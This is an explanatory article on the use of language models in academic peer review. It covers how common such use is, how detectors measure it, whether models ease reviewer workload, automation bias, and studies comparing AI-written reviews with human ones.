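# Language models in peer review: bias, accountability and reviewer fatigue

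## How peer review works and where language models enter it

Peer review is the practice of asking independent experts to judge a piece of research before a journal publishes it or a conference accepts it. These reviewers read the manuscript, report on its strengths and faults, and recommend for or against it. A more senior researcher then weighs the reports. Graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors do much of the reviewing, nearly always without pay, as Verma points out in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (2026). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives priority to peer-reviewed work, and academic careers often depend on peer review, as Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues note in *The AI Review Lottery* (2024).

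Since late 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, reviewers have been able to hand parts of reviewing to software. A large language model (LLM) is a computer program trained on large amounts of text to predict which words come next. With further training it follows instructions, so a reviewer can give it a paper and ask for a summary, a smoother paragraph or a complete review.

### One paper, from submission to decision

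Most of the evidence on language models in reviewing comes from computer science, where the leading conferences review full papers and carry about as much weight as journals. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest, received 24,661 papers in 2026. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 17,886 reviewers, 1,728 area chairs, 251 senior area chairs and four program chairs handled them. On average, each reviewer wrote about five reviews and each area chair oversaw about fourteen papers.

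Peer review begins with assigning reviewers to each paper. At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another large machine learning conference, reviewers first bid on the papers they would like to read. An algorithm then matches papers to reviewers based on their bids, expertise and conflicts of interest. A paper typically gets three or more reviewers.

Each reviewer reads the paper and files a review before seeing the other reviewers' opinions. This independence matters because a venue gains little from a third review that repeats the first two. A review contains free text on strengths and weaknesses, questions for the authors, an overall score and a rating of the reviewer's confidence. ICLR reviewers in 2024 scored papers from 1 to 10, with 5 just below the bar for acceptance and 6 just above it. ICML used a scale of 1 to 6 in 2026.

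After the reviews are in, the authors write a rebuttal to answer questions and correct misreadings. Reviewers can now see the other reviews, discuss the paper and change their scores, but 75% to 81% of reviews stay the same, according to figures cited in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026). The area chair then writes a meta-review, which sums up the reviews and recommends acceptance or rejection. Senior area chairs compare these recommendations across papers, discuss borderline cases and make the final decisions with the program chairs. ICML accepted 26.6% of its 2026 submissions.

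At a journal, an editor does the chair's job. The editor can reject a manuscript without sending it out for review, or invite a few specialists to review it, any of whom may decline. There is no common deadline and often no numerical score. Authors usually revise the manuscript instead of only replying to the reviewers. The same reviewers may read the new version, and the process can repeat for several rounds.

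Conferences have struggled to find enough qualified reviewers as submissions have grown. ICML has responded with reciprocal reviewing, which requires qualified authors to review for the conference if they want it to consider their own work, so some people review because they have to. In a survey by Kim and colleagues after the 2026 conference, 71.7% of the reviewers who responded were also authors there.

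Venues also differ in whether reviewers and authors know each other's names. In single-blind review, reviewers know who wrote the paper, but authors don't know who reviewed it. Double-blind review also hides the authors' names from reviewers. ICLR, ICML and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) are double-blind, while many journals remain single-blind. ICLR also posts its reviews online for both accepted and rejected papers. Few other venues do, which is why so much of the evidence about LLMs in peer review comes from ICLR.

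### Four uses of a language model

In the lightest use, a reviewer asks the model to explain an unfamiliar method or summarise related work, forms their own opinion of the paper, writes the review, and then uses the model to correct the English. In 2026, ICML put each main-track reviewer under one of two rules. One banned LLMs completely, and the other allowed them only for these tasks.

A model can also give feedback on a review that a person has drafted, for instance by pointing out a vague criticism, and leave the rewriting to the reviewer. ICLR tried this in 2025 in a study of more than 20,000 reviews. Baumann, Pei and colleagues report in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) that about 27% of the reviewers who received feedback updated their reviews.

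Drafting with a language model covers a wider range of uses. To test software that detects machine-written text, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, assembled 50,156 reviews with varying amounts of human input. For some, a model wrote the review from only the paper and the conference's reviewing guidelines. For others, it expanded the key points of a human-written review. In the expanded reviews, the model writes the prose but the judgement is a person's. When the model works from only the paper and guidelines, it supplies the judgement too, even if a person signs the review. An author may be unable to tell which kind of review they have received.

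ICML's permissive rule still barred reviewers from asking a model for an outline or a list of the paper's weaknesses, which it treated as handing over judgement. Even so, 16.2% of reviewers working under the rule reported in the survey that a model had drafted an outline or parts of their review, and 14.8% that they had used one to identify strengths or weaknesses.

For an official AI review, the venue runs the model itself and labels the output, and no reviewer has to sign it. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) added one AI review to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review at its 2026 conference. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) describe this as the largest deployment so far.

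Chairs and editors also use LLMs. ICML gave its area chairs no specific guidance on LLMs in 2026, and 75 of the 160 who answered the survey had used one. Of the 72 who described their use, 47.2% had used an LLM to polish their writing and 45.8% to synthesize the reviewers' views, which is the main function of a meta-review. Only 5.6% said it had drafted parts of the meta-review. Russo Latona and colleagues worry more about LLM use in meta-reviews than in reviews, since a paper has several reviews but only one meta-review.

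Journals have mostly adopted AI for tasks that support peer review. *AI in Peer Review*, by Dase, Colin-Arce and colleagues, describes tools that match manuscripts to reviewers, check whether a submission fits a journal's standards and do basic copy-editing. Most publishers forbid reviewers to upload manuscripts to an AI system, because they are confidential.

### How common the use is

In a survey of ICML 2026 reviewers, 50.5% of the 1,311 who answered the question said they had used an LLM at some point in the review process. Of those users, 73.8% had edited or polished their own text with it, 66.5% had used it to understand the paper and 37.5% to review related work. But only about one reviewer in fourteen took part, the organisers had excluded people they had caught breaking the rules, and prize-winning reviewers were over-represented. Self-reports probably understate use. Among reviewers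 under the complete ban, 22.5% admitted to using an LLM, but when Kim and colleagues ran a sample of the conference's reviews through Pangram, a commercial detector, it classed only 52.2% of those on papers under the ban as human-written. The share was 37.0% for papers under the permissive rule.

Analysing the text of reviews doesn't depend on reviewers being candid about their use of language models, but it has other problems. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) gave an early large-scale estimate, using a method based on word choice that later studies borrowed. In the reviews for ICLR 2024, the first edition reviewed after ChatGPT's release, a sentence was 34.7 times as likely to contain "meticulous" as before, and 9.8 times as likely to contain "commendable".

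The researchers gathered reviews that people had written before ChatGPT existed. They then had a model write reviews of papers, following the instructions that human reviewers receive. For each collection they counted how often every adjective turns up in a sentence, leaving out technical terms. This gave them two profiles, P for human sentences and Q for model sentences. They treated any new batch of reviews as a blend of the two:

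(1 − α)P + αQ

Here α is the share of sentences that appear to come from LLM writing. The estimate is the value of α that makes the observed sentences most probable, found by maximising the sum of log[(1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x)] over all sentences x.

Suppose, for illustration, that "commendable" occurs in 1 of every 1,000 human sentences, 30 of every 1,000 model sentences, and 4 of every 1,000 sentences in a new batch of reviews. A blend with about 10% model sentences would produce that rate. The real calculation estimates the share of model sentences from all the adjectives at once, without anyone having to decide whether a particular review came from a machine.

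Liang and colleagues tested the method on mixtures with a known α, and the error stayed below 2.4 percentage points. They estimated α at 6.5% for the 2023 Conference on Robot Learning, 9.1% for NeurIPS 2023, 10.6% for ICLR 2024 and 16.9% for EMNLP 2023, a conference on language processing. For the reviews they had from before ChatGPT, the method gave between 1.6% and 2.4%, so a couple of points in these estimates are noise. They found no significant rise at 15 Nature portfolio journals.

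The weakness of α is that it measures who worded the text, so it can be high even if humans made every judgement. Proofreading with ChatGPT barely changed α, but using it to expand a reviewer's bullet points into full prose raised α about as much as generating a review from scratch.

Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to individual reviews and counted a review as LLM-assisted when α exceeded 15%. At the latest ICLR in their data, which run to 2025, 26.65% of reviews exceeded that threshold. But Liang and colleagues designed the method for large collections because verdicts on single texts are unstable, and one review contains few sentences to count. Sharma and colleagues also built their LLM profile from two OpenAI models, so they may have missed reviewers who used other models.

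Commercial detectors judge texts one at a time. Russo Latona and colleagues ran GPTZero on all 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024 and flagged those it scored as less than 50% likely to be human. They also ran it on reviews from earlier years, when nearly every flag had to be a false alarm, and subtracted that false-alarm rate. That left 15.8% of reviews, and 49.4% of submissions had at least one. They call this a lower bound because they corrected for false alarms but not for reviews the detector missed.

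*Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) examined reviews for ICLR 2026 with a newer Pangram model that sorts text into five grades, from fully human to fully AI-generated. The model graded 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. Emi works for the company that sells the detector. The model never graded a fully human review from 2022 as fully AI-generated, but that test does not show how well it separates generated reviews from heavily edited ones. This limitation becomes serious when organisers punish people on a detector's evidence. In response to complaints about generated reviews, ICLR restated its policy that reviewers must disclose any LLM use and are responsible for the output.

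The newest counts come from *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026). Gusev ran two detectors, MELD and GigaCheck, on ICLR reviews from 2020 to 2027. The 2027 reviews became public in November 2026. Gusev set each detector to flag one in a thousand of 110,080 reviews from before 2023.

| Reviews | Source | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 | Liang and colleagues | Sentences that look LLM-written | 10.6% |
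| ICLR 2024 | Russo Latona and colleagues | Reviews flagged by GPTZero, minus expected false alarms | 15.8% |
| ICLR 2024 | Gusev | Reviews flagged by MELD / by GigaCheck | 6.1% / 5.8% |
| ICLR 2025 | Sharma and colleagues | Reviews with more than 15% LLM-like text | 26.65% |
| ICLR 2025 | Gusev | Reviews flagged by MELD / by GigaCheck | 17.8% / 15.9% |
| ICLR 2026 | Emi | Reviews labelled fully AI-generated | 21% |
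| ICLR 2026 | Gusev | Reviews flagged by MELD / by GigaCheck | 44.6% / 16.5% |
| ICLR 2027 | Gusev | Reviews flagged by MELD / by GigaCheck | 62.7% / 16.8% |

The best-known estimates of language model use in peer review, 10.6%, 15.8%, 26.65% and 21%, do not form a trend because they measure different things. The first is a share of sentences, the second a share of reviews that were flagged, the third a share of reviews above a chosen threshold, and the fourth a share of reviews with no apparent human wording. Even for ICLR 2024 alone, estimates range from 5.8% to 15.8%.

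MELD and GigaCheck, two detectors with the same false-alarm rate, flagged 62.7% and 16.8% of 2027 reviews respectively. Part of the gap comes from polishing. When Gusev had a model polish human reviews while keeping every point, MELD flagged 39.5% of them and GigaCheck 7.7%. GigaCheck also missed about a third of 5,000 reviews that five models had written from the paper alone, although it caught 99 of 100 from a newer model. MELD's 2027 figure therefore includes polished reviews as well as generated ones, GigaCheck's probably leaves out some generated ones, and nobody knows precisely what share of reviews is fully generated. Comparing one detector's results across years is safer. MELD's count grew tenfold in three years, which is good evidence that LLM use of some kind is still spreading, although Gusev's samples from 2026 on also include papers that authors later withdrew.

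Other venues show the same pattern. At NeurIPS 2025, MELD flagged 18.6% of reviews and GigaCheck 9.4%. For accepted papers at ICML 2026, the figures were 51.5% and 30.2%. The journals that Liang and colleagues found unaffected in 2023 were all in the Nature portfolio. Gusev's five journal sources are different ones, and reviews there have clearly changed. Of reviews from 2019 to 2023, MELD flagged at most 2.6% at any of the five. From 2024 on, it flagged 31.4% at the PLOS journals, 29.3% at F1000Research and its sister platforms, 21.3% at the geoscience publisher Copernicus, 16.9% at BMC Medicine and 11.5% at the physics publisher SciPost. GigaCheck's rates are lower everywhere, from 3.1% at SciPost to 22.9% at PLOS, but they also rose at all five. These journals publish their reviews, mostly for accepted papers only. Most journals keep reviews confidential, so outsiders cannot measure the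 rate there.

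## Reviewer fatigue and whether language models save time

Reviewer fatigue is the decline in willingness, time or care that follows from too many requests to review. Editors and researchers often use the phrase loosely, for anything from a full inbox to a careless review, so it is hard to say what a language model would fix. A model that drafts text might reduce the time each review takes, but it would not reduce the number of papers, and tired reviewers who use it may read less closely than before. Conferences publish exact counts of papers and reviews, but figures on hours spent and invitations declined are scarce.

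### How much work reaches each reviewer

ICML received 6,538 papers in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026, a rise of 277%. Kim and colleagues report that submissions to CHI, a leading conference on how people interact with computers, rose by 112% to 6,730 over the same three years. Language models can't be the whole cause, because machine learning was growing fast before ChatGPT. Wei, Holt and colleagues report in *Position* (2026) that NeurIPS submissions grew from 1,678 in 2014 to 17,491 in 2024, which is about 26% a year. ICML's growth from 2023 to 2026 was roughly 56% a year.

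A conference can absorb growth in submissions by recruiting more reviewers. AAAI received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before, but Verma notes that its program committee tripled to 28,000 members. That left about a third fewer papers per member than a year earlier. At ICML, 17,310 main-track reviewers wrote 90,822 reviews in 2026, about 5.2 each.

Recruiting on that scale brings in people with less experience. The largest group of reviewers in ICML's post-conference survey had served in only two or three review cycles at ICML, NeurIPS or ICLR, and more than a third of all respondents did not yet have a PhD. The counts also cover only one venue. Someone who reviews for ICML may review for NeurIPS a few months later and for journals all year, so their total load can be well above 5.2 reviews.

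At journals, more submissions mean more work for editors first. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) found that submissions to *Organization Science*, a management journal, were 42% higher in the 23 months from January 2024 than in the 23 months from January 2022. The surge during the COVID-19 pandemic had been 20%. Yet the journal's 10,389 reviews in text form since 2021 came from 2,519 people, or about four each. A typical reviewer therefore wrote fewer of them in five years than an ICML reviewer wrote in one spring. According to *More Versus Better, Part III*, the journal's editors also shield reviewers from part of the surge by rejecting the great majority of AI-written papers without sending them out for review.

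### Hours, willingness and care

How long a review takes is the least documented part of the problem. King and Worthington name reviewers' time and the difficulty of recruiting reviewers among the large burdens of peer review, but venues do not routinely time reviews. In their ICML trial, Kim and colleagues measured scores, confidence and review length, and relied only on what reviewers told them afterwards for the hours spent.

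Willingness to review should be easiest to observe at journals, where people can decline, though few journals publish their refusal rates. Refusals are a poor measure at a conference with reciprocal reviewing, where lower willingness is more likely to show up as worse reviews. Even so, area chairs at ICML invited 486 extra reviewers after reviewing had begun.

Kim and colleagues cite a survey of 307 CHI reviewers whose main motives were encouraging good research, giving something back and learning about new work. Some of the ICML respondents wanted better rewards, so that reviewing would feel less "like an unpaid tax on doing research". Kim and colleagues argue that manuscripts a model wrote with little oversight from the authors may weaken these motives further, because feedback on such a paper is unlikely to teach anyone anything.

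There is more evidence about how much care reviewers take. Wei and colleagues found that most ICLR reviewers between 2019 and 2025 stayed silent after the authors had replied to them. Those who did answer wrote fewer than 150 words on average, while authors wrote more each year. Silent reviewers may still have read the reply and seen no reason to change the score. Kim and colleagues describe a more worrying experiment, in which researchers inserted a flaw into work under review at a major machine learning conference and only one of 79 human reviews identified it. But neither result compares busy reviewers with less busy ones, so both are evidence of limited care but don't show that workload caused it.

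Gartenberg and colleagues report that the quality of reviews at *Organization Science* has dropped sharply since November 2022, mostly because of heavily AI-generated reviews. Their quality measures are largely readability formulas and counts of features such as jargon and hedging, so the drop is good evidence that the prose got worse but only indirect evidence that reviewers read the papers less closely.

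### What reviewers say about time saved

Kim and colleagues asked the ICML reviewers who had used an LLM how it had affected their work. Of the roughly 650 who answered, 76.3% said they had spent less time and 66.6% less effort, while 12.5% said they had spent more time and 10.9% more effort. Of 73 area chairs who had used a model for their duties, 72.6% reported spending less time and 74.0% less effort.

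Most users felt that they worked faster, but how much faster is unknown. Respondents chose among five options, from a significant decrease to a significant increase, and the 76.3% includes both people who reported saving a little time and people who reported saving a lot. They were also comparing their review with a hypothetical one written without a language model, about two months after the reviewing period. Kim and colleagues cite other research in which people misjudged how much they used AI and overestimated its benefits.

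Only people who had used a model answered these questions, and people who don't expect a model to save them time tend not to use one. Among area chairs who explained why they had not used a model, 30.5% said they didn't need one. One wrote that checking a model's work seemed to take about as long as doing the job without it.

Of the reviewers who used LLMs, 76.2% said the model had improved their reviews. But in the conference's randomised trial of its two rules on LLM use, area chairs rated the two sets of reviews almost the same. Many reviewers ignored their rule, so the comparison is only a rough test of that claim. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about the same reviewers' reports on whether LLMs saved them time.

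Measuring whether language models save reviewers time would need a comparison of reviewing with and without a model. NeurIPS set up an experiment for 2026 that makes this comparison. For each paper, software randomly assigns a consenting reviewer to work unaided, to use a built-in LLM freely, or to use it with structured guidance. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which condition produced them. The organisers log all messages between the reviewer and the model and survey the reviewers, but their published plan does not include hours among the outcomes. The logs would also not capture the time a reviewer spends reading the paper alone.

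### Where the saved time goes

Reviewers who use language models spend some of the time they save on checking the output. ICML required every reviewer to read the whole main body of the paper and to take responsibility for everything in the review, whether or not they used a model. A reviewer who follows these rules can save time on background, related work and wording, but then has to verify the explanation, the citations and the rephrased sentences. In the survey, 83.7% of LLM users said they had read and verified the output very or extremely carefully. If that is accurate, checking took up a good part of the time they saved.

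Some of the time saved becomes work for other people. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, surveyed 230 publications and institutional records and concluded that trustworthy evaluation is the scarce resource. Software can now produce papers and reviews quickly, but validating evidence, judging soundness and novelty, and making decisions that someone is accountable for still take a lot of work. They add that safeguards redistribute the work. ICML's organisers, for example, checked by hand every review flagged by their test for forbidden LLM use.

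Reviews also get longer. In the 2025 ICLR trial of automated feedback, updated reviews grew by 80 words, according to *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025). Papers under ICML's permissive rule received reviews that were on average about 250 characters (7%) longer than those of similar papers that the organisers had randomly moved to the ban. The difference is trivial for one review, but an ICML area chair handles about fourteen papers with nearly four reviews each, so the extra text adds up to some 13,000 characters, the length of four more reviews.

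The longer reviews may be worth the extra reading, since blinded evaluators judged the updated ICLR reviews more informative and their writers participated more in the discussion with authors. But length itself influences such judgements, as the trial's report, *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025), acknowledges in its discussion of earlier work. In a 2022 NeurIPS experiment, evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had padded without adding anything useful.

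Language models may add most to reviewers' workload by helping authors write papers faster. The clearest counts of submissions come from arXiv, where researchers post papers without peer review. Submissions there doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024. They nearly doubled again within two years, reaching 40,363 in September 2026 and generating almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators. Boboris (2026) reports these figures in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* and announces that, in response, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions a month since 1 October 2026. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv works out good practice for authors with advanced AI tools.

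The cap binds only the person who submits the paper, so members of a large collaboration can take turns, as the blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out the next day. Avasthi (2026) objects to the cap in principle, because rejected papers count towards the limit and because the amount of science that enters the record now depends on how much volunteer moderators can handle instead of on how much science people are doing. In October, the first month under the cap, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4% more than in September, though nobody knows how many would have arrived without the cap.

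Gartenberg and colleagues cite a study that found authors who adopted AI uploaded 36% more preprints than those who did not. Many of these preprints will also go to a journal or a conference. The study's data end in June 2024, and adopters may already have been more productive. Gartenberg and colleagues attribute nearly all the growth in submissions at their own journal to AI-generated writing, because submissions with little or no AI text fell while every other category rose. That alone doesn't prove that AI caused the growth, since some authors who would have submitted anyway now write with a model. Their stronger evidence is that AI writing rose most at business schools whose publishing had responded most to an official list of prestigious journals. This suggests that where careers depend on the number of papers, authors use AI to submit more of them.

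### When more papers cancel faster reviews

Faster reviewing reduces the total workload only if the number of papers grows slowly enough. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 reviews take five hours each, or 5,000 hours in total. If a language model cuts the time per review by 20%, to four hours, but 25% more papers bring the number of reviews to 1,250, the total is still 5,000 hours.

In general, if s is the share of time saved on each review and g is the growth in papers, the workload changes by a factor of

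(1 − s) × (1 + g)

With s = 0.2 and g = 0.25, this is 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Total hours stay the same when the saving is g / (1 + g). The table applies that formula to the growth figures, assuming that every paper receives as many reviews as before.

| Venue and period | Source | Growth in papers | Time saving per review needed to keep total hours level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | Invented numbers | 25% | 20% |
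| *Organization Science*, 2022–23 to 2024–25 | Gartenberg and colleagues | 42% | 30% |
| AAAI, 2025 to 2026 | Verma | about 100% | about 50% |
| CHI, 2023 to 2026 | Kim and colleagues | 112% | 53% |
| ICML, 2023 to 2026 | Kim and colleagues | 277% | 73% |

These are average savings over all reviewers, including those who use no model. Only half of the reviewers in the ICML survey had used one, so a 20% average would require users to save about 40%. On the other hand, papers that editors reject unread take up no reviewer time, though they still add to the editors' hours. At *Organization Science*, editors reject most AI-written papers this way.

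Total hours can also stay level while the load per person changes. AAAI's committee grew faster than its submissions, so each member had less to do even if no review got any quicker. The field as a whole spent more hours, but more people shared them. For conferences, recruiting has probably reduced the individual load more than any plausible saving from language models, though it makes the reviewer pool less experienced.

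The formula doesn't account for why the number of papers grew. If 70% of authors took up AI and each wrote 36% more papers as a result, the number of papers would grow by about 25%, which would cancel a 20% time saving. If most of the growth would have happened anyway, reviewers are better off with the faster tool than without it, even though they work as much as before.

### From fatigue to automation bias

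Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. Fatigue plausibly makes it worse, because a hurried reviewer can skip the checking without anyone noticing. Skipping it also saves the most time, so the reviewers who report the greatest relief could include some of the least careful.

The most direct evidence from peer review is self-reported. Kim and colleagues read free-text answers from 527 ICML reviewers about whether any of their own LLM use might have been inappropriate. Those who acknowledged inappropriate or borderline use commonly cited workload and time pressure. Respondents often said that feeling overwhelmed led them to "rely more heavily on LLM assistance than intended". One thought they might sometimes have been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment". Among the remedies respondents requested, fewer papers per reviewer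 was one of the most common.

Admissions like these show that some tired reviewers relied too much on a model. The survey's other answers give a rough idea of how many might have done so. About 16% of LLM users rated their checking as less than very careful, and 17.4% would hesitate to stand behind at least a few claims in their submitted reviews. However, Kim and colleagues asked only LLM users these questions, and reviewers who worked without an LLM might hesitate just as often.

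Official AI reviews offer a different kind of test, because reviewers see them whether or not they asked for them. Verma reports that after AAAI's 2026 pilot, about one in seven respondents from the committee and chairs said the AI review had changed their evaluation, while more than half said it had not. Changing an evaluation is sometimes the right response, and about half of this group thought the AI reviews had found problems that human reviewers would have missed. Establishing automation bias would require knowing how often reviewers went along with an AI review that was wrong.

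ICML's trial is somewhat reassuring, because paper scores hardly differed between reviewers who could use a model for limited tasks and those who could not. But most of the allowed tasks did not involve using the model to judge the paper, and an average over nearly a thousand papers might not show the effect of a few exhausted reviewers following a bad suggestion.

For firmer evidence, Kim and colleagues cite studies of tasks other than peer review. In some, AI assistance biased people's judgements, encouraged them to rely on its output and gave them less practice at critical thinking. In others, it helped people judge better or learn. Reviewers' expertise in work close to their own may protect them from these harms, but they often work alone against a deadline, with nobody checking how they reached their opinion.

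Reviewers might check less carefully even without seeing any AI output. Gans (2026), in *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review*, argues that an AI report can change what reviewers investigate even if it arrives after they submit their reviews, provided they know in advance which issues it will cover. A reviewer who expects software to check the statistics has less reason to check them, and if the software misses an error, the reviewer may not have looked for it either. Gans suggests that journals randomly vary who receives the AI assessment and compare how much reviewers disagree. This would let journals evaluate different policies without knowing each manuscript's true quality.

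## Whether machine reviews can replace some human work

An AI review saves reviewers work only if the venue then asks less of them. If the venue still requires the same number of human reviews, someone has to read the AI review as well. Any savings therefore depend on whether machine reviews are good enough to replace human ones, and for which parts of the job. Several studies have compared machine and human reviews since 2025, and their results look contradictory at first.

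### How AAAI produced 22,977 reviews

Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, describe the system behind AAAI's official AI reviews, which they built around GPT-5, an OpenAI model. The system first converted each PDF into text with marked-up equations and tables, because the model often misread these in the PDF alone. The model received both versions and worked through five stages, each building on the findings of the ones before:

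1. **Story:** it examined the problem, the gap the authors claimed to fill, and whether the evidence supported their main argument.
2. **Presentation:** it assessed how clear and well organised the paper was.
3. **Evaluations:** it checked the datasets, the statistics and the comparisons with other methods, and could run code to do so.
4. **Correctness:** it checked equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables, again with the option of running code.
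5. **Significance:** it searched the web for related work, with instructions to use only published papers from leading venues and to ignore preprints.

The model then combined its findings into a draft, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims, factual mistakes and unclear citations, and wrote a corrected version. The final review listed strengths, weaknesses and references, but gave no score or recommendation.

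A second model screened the reviews for problems such as offensive language or clues to the authors' identities, and the organisers inspected the cases it flagged. They also checked the 1,356 citations in a random sample of 100 reviews and found one error, a wrong venue for a real paper. The system finished all the reviews in less than 24 hours for under $1 per paper, which OpenAI paid as a sponsor.

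In the first phase, each paper had an AI review alongside at least two human reviews. Senior committee members and area chairs could use the AI review when deciding which papers advanced to the second phase, where authors could reply to it. It did not replace any human reviewer, so the pilot can't show how much work AI reviews would save.

To test how many errors the system catches, Biswas and colleagues also had a model insert 783 flaws into copies of 120 papers from the previous year's conference. The full system's reviews identified 63.9% of the flaws, compared with 42.9% for reviews written from a single prompt. The full system did best on flaws in correctness (76.4%) and worst on flaws in significance (44.8%). No human reviewers took the test, so the figures show that the staged checks help but not how the system compares with people.

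### What authors and reviewers thought of the AAAI reviews

After the reviews came out, authors and committee members could fill in a questionnaire about any review they could access, human or AI. The organisers received 5,834 responses, which used a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table shows the differences in average rating that Biswas and colleagues report in their text.

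| Statement about the review | AI average minus human average |
|---|---|
| Accurately identified technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raised points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 |
| Gave useful suggestions on presentation | +0.54 |
| Gave useful suggestions on research design | +0.49 |
| Was thorough | +0.48 |
| Overemphasised minor issues | +0.38 (worse) |
| Made technical errors itself | +0.22 (worse) |
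| Gave wrong or unhelpful suggestions | +0.11 (worse) |

The AI reviews did better than the human reviews on six of nine criteria. They caught more errors and also made more of their own, as one would expect from a reviewer that raises many points.

The survey has some weaknesses. Participation was voluntary, and respondents knew which reviews came from a machine. Committee members supplied about 71% of the responses on AI reviews, while authors supplied about 65% of those on human reviews, so the pooled averages mix differences between reviews with differences between respondents. When Biswas and colleagues separated the groups, authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. Authors may also be kinder to a review that has no score and can't directly get their paper rejected.

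Respondents did not see the AI reviews as substitutes for human ones. Among committee members, 49.4% agreed that the AI review had missed points a human would probably have caught, while 46.6% agreed that it had raised concerns a human would have had difficulty catching. Only 13.8% had changed their evaluation because of it. In 320 written comments, the most common complaint specific to the pilot was that the AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly, which are the judgements a chair most needs when choosing among technically sound papers.

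### Claude against paid experts

King and Worthington set up a harder comparison in October 2026, using human reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to review faculty members' drafts before journal submission. The experts read the whole paper and write at least one and a half to two pages of constructive advice. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality. The study covered 124 papers and 134 human reviews, since ten papers had two.

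Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, reviewed each paper under two conditions. In the "matched" condition, it received the anonymised paper and the same instructions as the human reviewers, with no tools. In the "tuned" condition, it had a prompt written for the task and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review. GPT-5.5, from OpenAI, then compared the human and AI reviews without being told which was which.

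King and Worthington tried to rule out several ways in which the comparison could have favoured the AI:

- **Shared origin.** The judge came from a different company than the reviewer, so no model marked its own work.
- **Order.** The judge saw every pair in both orders, and a review won only if the judge preferred it both times.
- **Irrelevant criteria.** The judge decided which topics mattered for a paper before it saw either review, so a paper without figures was not marked on figures.
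- **Style.** They rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style and ran the comparison again, in case the judge simply liked AI prose.
- **Length.** They also compared only reviews of similar length.

Turner (2026) notes in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the AI reviews kept their lead under the style and length controls. King and Worthington report that the AI review ranked higher in 87% to 100% of pairs, overall and in every area they examined. GPT-5.5 chose the AI review in all 132 pairs where its verdict did not depend on the order of the reviews, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). The first comparison used only the reviews. When the researchers later added the full manuscript, the judge still chose the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs, Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored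 top human experts in blind comparisons*.

Three former journal editors each compared ten randomly chosen pairs of reviews, without knowing that one review in each pair came from a machine. They preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements. In a separate check of the matched reviews, 57 of 1,039 assessed AI claims (5.5%) contradicted the manuscript, compared with 152 of 956 human claims (15.9%).

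Critics focus on the judges. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, points out that the former editors had not read the papers as closely as an author or reviewer would, so they could not really assess the reviews' scientific depth. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, adds that the editors may not have been experts in the papers' fields. He also notes that a language model generated the areas on which the AI judge compared the reviews, and that nobody checked these against areas chosen by people. He still credits the study with many robustness checks.

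The criticism of the editors considerably weakens their 26 of 30 result, because a confident, well-organised review can look better than a brief one that has found the real problem. It weakens the check on incorrect claims less, since that check compared the reviews with the manuscripts, but the check can't show whether a correct claim mattered. King and Worthington acknowledge that they did not measure whether authors' revisions improved the papers, or what would happen if a whole field switched to AI reviews. The study also didn't look at editors' decisions to accept or reject, and its results may not hold beyond rapidPeer and the social sciences. King and Worthington helped create and run rapidPeer, which they disclose as a conflict of interest, although their finding is unfavourable to the service's reviewers.

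### Scientists rating one criticism at a time

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) used human experts as judges in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. They recruited 45 scientists in the physical, biological and health sciences and gave them papers from their own subfields. The 82 papers had appeared in *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*. The researchers used the pre-review manuscripts and the journals' published reviews.

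Every review was split into single criticisms, 2,960 in all. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, then whether the correct ones were significant. For those with at least some significance, they also judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. This took 469 hours.

GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a measure combining the three judgements, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did about as well as the best-rated human. All three models beat the lowest-rated human on every dimension. The models made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated human, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported. About a quarter of the issues they raised did not appear in any human review.

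The models wrote at most five criticisms per paper, though, and 4.2 on average, while the average human review contained 8.8. A reviewer limited to five points can leave out the weak ones. If the best-rated humans wrote reviews of average length, they made about four good criticisms per review (48.2% of 8.8), against two or three for GPT-5.2. Whole reviews were closer to a tie, with GPT-5.2 matching or beating the best-rated human on 48.6% of papers, according to the project's CMU Paper Reviewer page.

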